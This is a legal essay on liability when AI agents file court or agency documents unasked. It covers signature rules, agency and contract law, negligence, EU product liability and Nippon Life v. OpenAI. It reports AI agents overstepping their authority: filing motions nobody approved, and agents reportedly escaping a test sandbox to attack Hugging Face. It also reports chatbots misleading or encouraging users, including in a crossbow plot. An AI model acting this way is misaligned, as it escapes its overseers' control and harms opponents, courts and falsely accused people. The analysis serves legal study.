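There is no documented case of an AI agent filing a document in court without a person's approval. The false citations judges have dealt with were in documents that a lawyer or litigant chose to file, even if that person had not read them.

Filing in court is harder for an agent than submitting a police tip form, because electronic filing generally requires a registered account and starting a lawsuit usually costs money. An agent that already has a lawyer's password and payment details could meet both requirements, and nothing suggests that current agents would find the forms difficult.

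The lack of cases is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A document that an agent filed from a lawyer's account would look like any other document from that lawyer. The lawyer could let a harmless filing stand, or withdraw a mistaken one and call it a clerical error. Charlotin's database would probably miss such a filing or list it under the lawyer's name as another unchecked brief.

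## What makes a filing authorised?

A court's filing system records which account submitted a document, but not whether the account holder meant to submit it. This seldom mattered when the person filing was nearly always the account holder or someone in the same office. An AI agent with the password can file a document that nobody in the office decided to file. Whether that document counts as the account holder's depends on what the institution accepts as a signature, which varies between institutions.

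### How an institution ties a document to a person

A signature has legal force because of the intention behind it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model statute for American states, defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. A typed name at the end of an email or a click on "I agree" can qualify, but only if the person meant it as a signature.

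Anyone can type a lawyer's name, so courts also rely on the login. In *Waters v. Drake et al*, a federal court in Ohio explained why a typed signature deserves less trust on a document brought to the clerk's counter on a disk than on one filed electronically. Anyone can bring in a disk, but an electronic filing comes through an account that only a registered, identifiable user can log in to.

The person who signs or submits a document usually also vouches for its contents. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), anyone who signs a filing to the office certifies that statements made from their own knowledge are true, and acknowledges that a knowing and wilful falsehood can bring criminal penalties. The signer also certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, as lawyers do in federal court under Rule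 11.

When people file for themselves, the login identifies them, the signature shows that they meant to file, and the certification makes them answerable for the contents. An agent with the password can log in even if no one meant to file or checked the contents.

### When an agent files from a lawyer's account

Rule 5(d)(3)(C) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed electronic signatures since December 2018. A filing counts as a person's signature if they authorised it, it was made through their electronic filing account, and their name is on a signature block. The criminal rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, use almost the same wording and require people without lawyers to file on paper unless the court allows otherwise. The civil rules on paper filing are similar, so unauthorised electronic filings are mainly a problem with lawyers' accounts.

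Suppose a lawyer gives an agent her login so that it can follow a case and prepare drafts. One night the agent detects an approaching deadline and files a request for more time, with her name in the signature block. She learns of the filing the next morning.

The most natural reading of the rule is that the request is unsigned, because she had to authorise the filing and authorised only the access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reminds filers that a judge must strike an unsigned paper unless someone corrects the omission promptly after the court points it out. She could therefore adopt the request by signing it or disown it by leaving it unsigned.

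Many courts' local rules, by contrast, suggest that a filing made through a lawyer's account binds the lawyer. *Local Rule 11.4* of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois gives the use of a login and password the same force as the filer's signature for the purposes of Rule 11, and does not mention authorisation. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Electronic Signature and Signature Block* creates a presumption "for all purposes" that anything submitted through an account came from its holder.

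Local rules must be consistent with the national ones, so a local rule probably can't turn an unauthorised filing into a signed one. The two rules can be consistent if the court presumes that the account holder sent the document and lets her prove otherwise. Her evidence would be the agent's instructions and logs, which she controls. A judge would have good reason to be sceptical, because a lawyer whose brief cites invented cases would gain a lot by claiming that an agent had filed it unasked. No judge seems to have had to decide this yet.

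Disowning the filing might not clear her. To show that she never authorised the request, she would have to admit giving her login to software that could file without her, and courts have separate rules about that.

### Lending a court login

*Local Rule 5-7* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana prohibits filers from knowingly letting anyone but their "authorized agent" use their login. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of a person who acts for another. The bankruptcy court for the same district limits the term to staff of the filer's own firm or organisation and excludes co-counsel, who are lawyers from other firms on the same side of the case. If co-counsel may not use the login, an outside company's AI service presumably may not either.

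The Northern District of California is less strict. Its *Local Rule 5-1* lets an account holder authorise "another person" to file with the login, but the account holder remains fully responsible for any document filed that way. Software is not a person, so this permission arguably doesn't cover an AI agent. A lawyer could reply that she hasn't lent her login to anybody, because a program on her own computer is only a tool for using it. That argument is weaker when a vendor runs the agent on its own servers and stores the password there, because the vendor then has the password too.

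So far, courts have worried mainly about confidentiality when lawyers use outside services. *Protecting Your CM/ECF Account Credentials* (2023), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of New York, warns that sharing a login with an outside service can give that service access to sealed documents, in violation of a court order. CM/ECF is the federal courts' filing system, and lawyers log in to it through PACER, the courts' public records service.

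PACER's *Are there any limits to electronic filing privileges?* sets one rule for every federal district. Nobody may extract data from CM/ECF with a program or script that the court did not provide, and anyone who does can be prosecuted or sued. The rule does not cover using a script to file. A court may suspend the filing privileges of anyone it thinks is misusing them, so it could act against a badly behaved agent. But a lawyer can't tell in advance whether automated filing itself counts as misuse.

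Automated court filing is already on sale, although the question of what makes a filing authorised is unsettled. Skyvern's *How to Automate Legal and Court Filing Submissions on E-Filing Portals* (2026) advertises an AI system that operates a browser, logs in to CM/ECF with stored passwords, fetches the one-time login codes and submits filings in batches overnight, before staff arrive. CourtAlert sells a narrower service that lets paralegals and filing clerks retrieve a lawyer's PACER codes without having the lawyer's device. One-time codes are meant to make it more likely that the account holder is present, and both products remove much of that assurance.

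Skyvern describes review by a lawyer before submission as part of the process in one place and as available "when cases require validation" in another. Its sample program has no such step. It checks that a motion to dismiss is under 35 megabytes, has no password and contains no annotations. If the file passes, the program instructs the AI to log in and file it, even if the motion cites invented cases.

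Even so, a filing made with that program would probably count as signed. Whoever ran it chose the document and the case, so if that person was the lawyer or had her permission, the lawyer authorised the filing and the software only submitted it. Skyvern's offer to download stamped documents and extract case numbers from the portals may be a bigger problem, because it seems to conflict with PACER's ban on outside programs that extract data.

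### Who has to enter the signature

The patent office is stricter than the courts and requires each person who signs a document to enter their own signature. A secretary may not type a lawyer's signature, even if the lawyer tells them to, and the 2024 guidance applies the same rule to AI. An AI tool may fill in forms and upload documents, but it may not enter anyone's signature. It cannot have its own account, because a natural person must accept the terms. A lawyer also may not register it as support staff. Anyone who uses a tool to submit documents is responsible for keeping it within their own authorised access.

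This rule avoids the argument about what the lawyer permitted, because her signature is invalid if the agent entered it, even if she wanted the document filed. The office can strike the paper, end the proceeding or refer her for discipline. The rule makes it easier to say who broke it, but it doesn't make the breach easier to detect, because a forbidden signature looks the same on the screen as a valid one.

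IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) reports that USPTO has since withdrawn its guidance on inventions made with AI, in November 2025, and now regards AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment. That change concerned who counts as an inventor. The requirement to sign personally comes from the office's regulations, so it would remain even if the office withdrew the 2024 notice, which only explains it. If anything, the office has become stricter about who signs, and since 20 July 2026 it has required a registered practitioner's signature on patent papers from applicants based abroad.

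The IRS, the American tax authority, lets a professional preparer enter a taxpayer's PIN as the signature on an electronic return, but only after the taxpayer has approved that return. Before sending it, the preparer must have a signed Form 8879, in which the taxpayer declares under penalty of perjury that they have examined the return and authorises the preparer to enter the PIN.

| Institution | What makes the signature valid | If an agent files unasked |
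|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | The account holder authorised the filing, and their name is on it | Probably unsigned, but the court is likely to presume that the account holder sent it |
| Patent office | The named person entered it personally | Invalid, as it would be even if the person had asked for the filing |
| IRS, for a return sent by a preparer | The taxpayer signed a form for that particular return | Invalid, unless the taxpayer had already signed the form |

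The IRS approach seems the best suited to AI agents. It lets software submit the document, which software does well, but requires a record that a person approved that specific document. A taxpayer who signs the form without reading the return would still have to answer for the signature.

### Authority before and after the act

Courts have long used the law of agency to decide when an act done without permission still binds the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent claimed to act. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from the standard summary of the American rules, an agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act done.

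A paralegal could reasonably believe that the lawyer in the example wanted the request filed if her instructions were never to miss a deadline, but not if they were only to prepare drafts. Software has no beliefs to test, but a judge could ask what a sensible assistant would have understood from the same instructions. By that test, a standing instruction to manage an inbox seems to cover replying about a meeting but probably not accepting a supplier's new terms.

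*Apparent authority* protects outsiders by binding a principal to an agent's unauthorised act if the outsider reasonably believed that the agent had authority and that belief came from something the principal did. A lawyer who registers an account with the court and then hands over the login has arguably given the court and her opponent reason to believe that filings from the account are authorised, while a lawyer whose password was stolen by a hacker has not.

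Apparent authority is probably not enough for Rule 5(d)(3)(C). The rule requires that the person authorised the filing, and if lending a password were enough, that requirement would exclude little except filings made with a stolen one. Apparent authority is a better argument for an opponent who relied on the filing, for example by cancelling travel after the lawyer's agent asked for a postponement.

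*Ratification* means approving an act afterwards, which makes it binding as though the principal had authorised it from the start. The principal must know the important facts and accept the whole act or none of it. A principal can also ratify an act by conduct. If the lawyer learns of the request, says nothing and uses the extra time, she has probably ratified it.

Ratification can come too late. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission filed a petition with the US Supreme Court without the required authorisation from the Solicitor General, who represents the government there. The Solicitor General approved the petition after the filing deadline. The Court dismissed the case because a principal can't ratify an act that it could no longer perform itself.

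The Court was more generous in *Becker v. Montgomery* (2001). A prisoner without a lawyer had typed his name on a notice of appeal but not signed it by hand. The Court let him add the signature after the deadline, since the rules allow people to correct a missing signature.

A notice of appeal that an agent files without being asked could fall under either decision. If the only defect is a missing signature, the lawyer can supply one late, as Becker did. But Becker had decided to appeal before the deadline, and in the agent's case nobody had. The 1994 decision is therefore the closer match, and a client whose lawyer discovered the notice a day after the deadline might well lose the appeal.

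### Why the law treats software as a tool

The AI agent in these examples is not an agent under agency law. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship of trust that arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software is not a person, and it can neither consent nor owe anyone loyalty. Dalton Powell, writing on whether autonomous systems could become legal agents, explains that the Restatement instead classes computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of whoever uses them.

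Treating an AI agent as a tool simplifies matters for most purposes, because what a person does with a tool is that person's own act and nobody has to ask whether the tool had authority. The user also can't blame the software as if it were a disobedient employee. But a rule like 5(d)(3)(C) makes authorisation a condition, and the tool theory doesn't explain how to treat software that files a motion its user never wanted, since ordinary tools can't exceed their instructions.

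Some lawyers therefore think the traditional category of agency fits AI agents better than the tool theory implies. Winston Ma, writing for Bloomberg Government, argues that OpenClaw agents closely match the traditional pattern of agency, because the user delegates a goal, the software chooses the method, and the consequences fall on the user. He compares them to trustees, who have standing authority and use their own judgment in someone else's interest. He also considers the comparison imperfect, since the software owns nothing and its "fiduciary duty" is only a system prompt, the standing instructions its operator writes.

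Powell describes two ways software could become a legal agent. Legislators could recognise it as a person, or someone could give it control of a company, which is already a legal person. Lawyers call the second arrangement an algorithmic entity. Either would let a court ask whether the software had exceeded its authority, as it would with a human agent. But a human agent who claims authority they lack can owe compensation to the people they misled, and software without money could not pay it. The account holder might also escape liability by arguing that a separate legal person had acted beyond its powers.

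Blycha and colleagues make a less drastic proposal, to register AI agents as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company. They point out that current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to use a resource, but not whether anyone validly gave it the legal authority to act. The lawyer's login has the same weakness. It made the agent technically able to file, and neither the court nor the software could tell that she had meant the agent only to read and draft.

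### Whose act is it under contract law?

Commercial law has dealt with unattended machines for decades, because companies' computers ordered goods from one another long before language models existed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Act's term "electronic agent" covers any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual's review. Despite the name, the drafters describe such a program as a tool with "no independent volition of its own".

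Suppose a shop tells its software to keep printer paper in stock, and the software orders 1,000 boxes when 100 would have been plenty. Under section 9 of the Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which includes the acts of their electronic agent, according to the drafters' comments. The order is therefore attributable to the shop. Under section 14, a contract can exist even if no individual knew what the programs on either side were doing. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

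Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and have gained no benefit from them. This gives sellers a reason to show a confirmation screen. Section 10 doesn't cover errors made by the program itself, so the shop would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

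The drafters knew in 1999 that this scheme assumed programs would stay within their preset instructions. In their comments, they anticipated software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly, which leaves a good deal open for today's agents.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". UNCITRAL (2025) published the law with a guide, whose relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de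 las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) builds on the law with a draft set of contract terms for businesses.

The phrase "for that purpose" probably doesn't do much to help someone whose agent did something they never used it for, because the same article prevents anyone from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, and the guide does not require the user to know about each operation. Attribution only connects an action to a person rather than to the machine, and other law determines what that person owes.

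Article 8, which is optional, gives the user some relief. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A supplier that had never sold the shop more than 100 boxes might have to query an order for 1,000.

### Why these rules fit filings badly

This law's rule that an output is attributed to a person, not to the machine, does carry over to courts and agencies. Article 10 of the Model Law adds that using an automated system does not by itself excuse breaking a legal rule. The rest fits poorly, first because its scope is limited. The Model Law covers only the formation and performance of contracts, though UNCITRAL's guide suggests that its concepts could be useful elsewhere. The Uniform Act does extend to "governmental affairs", but it excludes one-sided acts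 and leaves filing requirements to optional sections on government records. It also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and its drafters had in mind "two willing parties". The Philadelphia police had a web form, but that hardly shows they had agreed to deal with an AI agent.

The protections against error also assume a trading partner. A supplier can compare an odd order with earlier ones and telephone the shop, and if the order was a mistake, the shop can send back the paper. A court clerk has no such way of knowing which motions a lawyer expected to file, so article 8 would rarely help the clerk. A filing can also affect people who never dealt with the sender, such as the opponent who misses a hearing or the man a false tip describes. They have nothing to return, and cancelling the document doesn't undo what happened to them.

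In contract law, the main question is whom an act binds, but a filing with a court or agency also requires someone to have vouched for its contents. Attributing a filing to someone can bind that person, but it can't replace an inquiry that nobody made. The USPTO guidance explicitly requires anyone who certifies a document to have reviewed it. If an agent files a patent paper unasked, attributing the paper to the lawyer would make her certification false as soon as the agent sends it.

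UNCITRAL's working group discussed a closely related rule on what a person intends or knows when their system acts alone. One suggestion was to infer the person's state of mind from how the system works and the circumstances in which they started it. The text leaves the rule out because contract laws vary so much, so judges will have to find the relevant factors case by case. That may be tolerable for an order of paper, but it is much harder to accept for a declaration under penalty, because the crime is to make a false statement knowingly and wilfully. A lawyer who didn't know that the document existed has not knowingly misstated anything in it. Her mistake was to give the agent a login that could file, and a law against false statements does not cover that.

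## Who is legally liable when no person made the decision?

Most civil claims do not require that anyone decided on the harmful act. A factory owner may have to pay for an explosion that nobody wanted, because the claim concerns what the owner did beforehand. Someone harmed by an AI agent can likewise point to an earlier decision, such as giving the agent a password or selling it without a safeguard. But each type of claim requires different proof, and several work best for injuries and damaged property, whereas an unwanted filing more often causes wasted legal fees or a false accusation.

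### Carelessness in deploying or supervising an agent

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused a harm that the law compensates. California's general rule, as summarised in the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. When an AI agent causes the harm, the carelessness could be giving it access it didn't need, ignoring earlier errors or leaving it unsupervised.

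Blycha and colleagues consider it a weak defence for a deployer to argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. Now that many cases of agents exceeding their instructions are public, a deployer ought to know that its own agent might do the same.

How much care is enough depends on cost as well as risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is careless if

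B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company's agent sends 500 letters a year, and an employee whose time costs $200 an hour could check each one in six minutes before it is sent. Checking them all would cost $10,000. If one letter in 100 would otherwise cause a loss of $3,000, the expected loss is $15,000, and skipping the check is careless. If one letter in 250 would cause that loss, the expected loss is $6,000, and skipping the check is reasonable. This assumes that the employee catches every bad letter, and it depends on the agent's error rate, which few deployers are likely to have measured.

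A law firm has less room to argue about the standard of care. Pierga (2026) notes in *GPT, Esquire* that the American Bar Association, in Formal Opinion 512, tells lawyers to review AI output carefully before relying on it. But an opponent who sues the firm for negligence will probably still fail, because American courts generally hold that a lawyer owes no duty of care to the other side. Such a duty would conflict with the lawyer's loyalty to the client. The opponent has also lost only money, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases. In practice, the opponent usually has to ask the judge in the original case for costs.

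### What California's AB 316 changes

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted through AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Without the statute, a defendant could have based that argument on an established rule. If one person acts carelessly and another person's independent choice then leads to harm, a court may hold that the choice broke the chain of causation. A deployer could have tried to argue that its agent's "choice" also broke the chain. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence, so AB 316 is mostly preventive.

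The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Suppose a property manager's AI agent emails a tenant a false eviction notice overnight, and the tenant pays for a hotel. The manager is not allowed to argue that the agent sent the notice by itself, but can argue that the tenant had already booked the hotel, that nothing in testing suggested the agent could send notices, or that the vendor had turned on the sending feature in an update. The tenant still has to prove carelessness, causation and a loss that the law compensates.

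The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be even narrower in practice, because a defendant who can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and much the same evidence supports both arguments. The statute also covers only civil actions by someone claiming harm, not prosecutions.

California's own lawsuit over autonomous agents relies on other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days in July. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agents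 had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Bonta alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. Both claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants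 court orders to change its practices, which would probably matter more to a company of its size.

### Paying for someone else's act

An employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The claimant has to prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, was doing the employer's work, and did something for which the claimant could have sued the employee directly.

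An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs even if it supervised the employee well. This rule would help claimants if an AI agent counted as an employee, but software has no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong for which an employer would have to pay. The rule applies only when a person commits the wrong. If an office manager carelessly gives an agent the firm's court password, for example, the firm may have to pay for the manager's carelessness.

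However, a company that supplies AI can be an agent in the legal sense. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge in California let the plaintiff pursue a claim that Workday, which supplies an AI tool for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The July 2024 ruling did not decide whether Workday had done anything wrong. The case concerned discrimination in hiring, so it applies to filings only by analogy.

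Lawmakers could make deployers strictly liable for their agents, much as employers are for their staff. Blycha and colleagues regard this as an open question and warn that companies would struggle to manage or insure the risk with current tools. Insurers cover employees' mistakes, which suggests they could adapt, but they have decades of claims data on employees and very little on agents.

A company is usually not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, which makes it harder to recover a loss when one company's AI agent passes work to another company's agent. But the company remains liable when the contractor carelessly performs a duty that the company may not delegate. The judge in *Lexos* held that a lawyer's duty to verify citations is one such duty.

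### False statements to customers

Misrepresentation is the only ground on which a claimant has won a well-known case about what an AI system said. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused him the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. As the Senate committee recounts, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

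In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot".

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Nobody at Air Canada had decided to give him the wrong advice, but the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

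The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Its reasoning would still apply easily to an agent that promises a customer a refund by email. It is less useful to the victim of a false filing, because this claim requires the victim to have relied on the false statement. The judge may rely on an invented case, but the opponent usually doesn't and instead spends money proving that it is false.

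A man named in a false police tip doesn't rely on the tip himself, so his natural claim is defamation. American law generally requires him to show that the defendant was at least careless about the truth. If the accusation appears in a court filing and is relevant to the case, most American courts will not hear a defamation claim.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. In the United States, the rules vary by state, courts disagree about whether software is a product, and claims for purely financial loss usually fail.

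The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The rules cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules. Each EU member state has to pass its own law to apply the directive, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament as of 4 December.

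A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is hard for an outsider to prove that an AI agent is defective, because the manufacturer has most of the evidence.

The directive therefore requires a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once a claimant has made a plausible case. This evidence could include an agent's logs and standing instructions. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

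Even after disclosure, a case may be too technical for the claimant to prove fully. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, and the manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) states in its introductory paragraphs that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, as an AI agent can, remains liable for the harm. This resembles AB 316, but under the directive the claimant need not prove carelessness. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would hardly work for invented citations, which researchers have documented for years, though it might for some new kind of behaviour.

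Under the directive, both the company that makes the finished agent and the developer of a defective model inside it can be liable. A company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, but a law firm that only uses a purchased agent does not. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither sold the product nor put it into service, which may exclude experimental models that cause harm during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have brought such harm into the European debate.

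The directive's main weakness for anyone harmed by a filing is that it covers only some kinds of loss. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Purely financial loss and harm to privacy are not covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that customers whose agents lose their money cannot recover it under the directive.

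The directive therefore does not cover an opponent's legal fees or a damaged reputation. If an agent falsely accused a man and he developed a recognised psychological illness as a result, he could claim for therapy and lost earnings, but not for the accusation itself. Someone whose agent deleted their emails could claim the cost of recovering private emails, but not work emails.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers invented citations, because it does not treat information as a product. A court could regard a made-up case in a brief as information, like an error in a book, or as a malfunction of the software that produced it. The claimant would still need to have suffered a type of loss that the directive covers.

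The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. For claims based on fault, it would have made evidence about high-risk AI systems easier to obtain and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. National law would still have determined which losses could be compensated, so the proposal could have helped with some of the financial claims that the product directive excludes.

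Claimants now depend on each country's ordinary fault rules for those losses. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the idea, and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is a little off, since the product directive already covers an exploding charger. Financial loss is the stronger case for a new law, and it can be just as serious for the victim.

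### Crimes that require intent

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines what happens when a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The agent can't be guilty, because in law it has no mind. The user wanted something lawful, and the developer may not have been able to predict what the agent would do.

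A user who wants the crime committed has no such protection. Under a long-standing rule, someone who gets an unknowing person to carry out a crime is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. Their guilt should be even clearer when they use software instead of a person. If a user tells an agent to send the police a false statement, the user commits the offence.

Krook also discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal palace in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot on the app Replika about his plan, and it had encouraged him. Krook thinks a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty of helping him. The judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

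Some offences require only recklessness, which usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A deployer that had seen its agent submit false forms and left it running might be reckless. American courts can also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, so a manager who arranges never to see what an agent sends could still be convicted. Someone who made an honest mistake with the settings probably would not have committed a crime.

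Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offence that does require intent. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability seems too harsh for a private user who followed the vendor's instructions, and a civil duty to pay would do more for the victim. Punishing recklessness is easier to defend because it requires a choice by the user.

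### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life, an insurer, is trying to make OpenAI pay for court filings that ChatGPT drafted. Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for long-term disability benefits in January 2024 and gave up the right to reopen it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes what Nippon alleges happened next. A year later, her lawyer told her that the settlement ruled out reopening the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

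A judge refused the motion in February 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. Dela Torre kept filing and brought a second lawsuit. Counts of her filings range from 58 to 74. Product Law Perspective, a blog by defence lawyers, reports that they included a subpoena in a case that was already over, accusations of forgery against the insurer's lawyers, and a citation to a federal decision that does not exist. Nippon spent nearly $300,000 responding.

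The insurer sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), the insurer wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law. It alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process and practised law without a licence.

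In Illinois, practising law includes preparing court documents and advising clients. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not represent them. Kalish thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the help ChatGPT gave her would clearly have broken the law. Pierga also concludes that a person would probably have broken it by doing what ChatGPT did, because ChatGPT assessed Dela Torre's own situation and helped draft her filings.

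Nippon may have chosen the wrong statute, however. It relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, but a newer one, in force since 1917, specifically forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with the help of a tool, and that her arguments were a matter for the judge hearing her cases. On the other two claims, it argued that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge and intent they require.

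Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because the company also praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a book of legal forms is useful without knowing or intending anything. But ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read a lawyer's letters to a client and tell her that he is misleading her.

Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations through its monitoring of chats. This seems harder to prove, because automated monitoring doesn't mean that anyone at OpenAI knew of the settlement. Nippon also argues that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, contradicts the company's description of ChatGPT as a system that merely predicts words.

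The case was still undecided in October 2026. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whose analysis Pierga discusses, argues that the case is really about a defective product, because OpenAI built a system that did not refuse to give legal advice. That theory would fail under the EU directive, since Nippon is a company and lost only money.

Dela Torre chose to file these documents, so even a win for Nippon would not establish who is liable when an agent files something without being asked. A ruling on whether a developer can intend what its model produces would matter in both situations.

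### How terms of service move risk to users

OpenAI told the court that its users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon says that OpenAI changed its policies in October 2025 to stop users from seeking legal advice, and that no such limit existed before.

Terms like these mainly affect the user's own claims. Someone who lost a case after following ChatGPT's advice would have to explain why they relied on it after agreeing not to. Software contracts often also cap what the vendor will pay. Some include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses if an outsider sues.

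Nippon never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so those terms can't directly bar its claim. They may still help OpenAI argue that Dela Torre caused the loss by misusing the product. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI's position is that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot.

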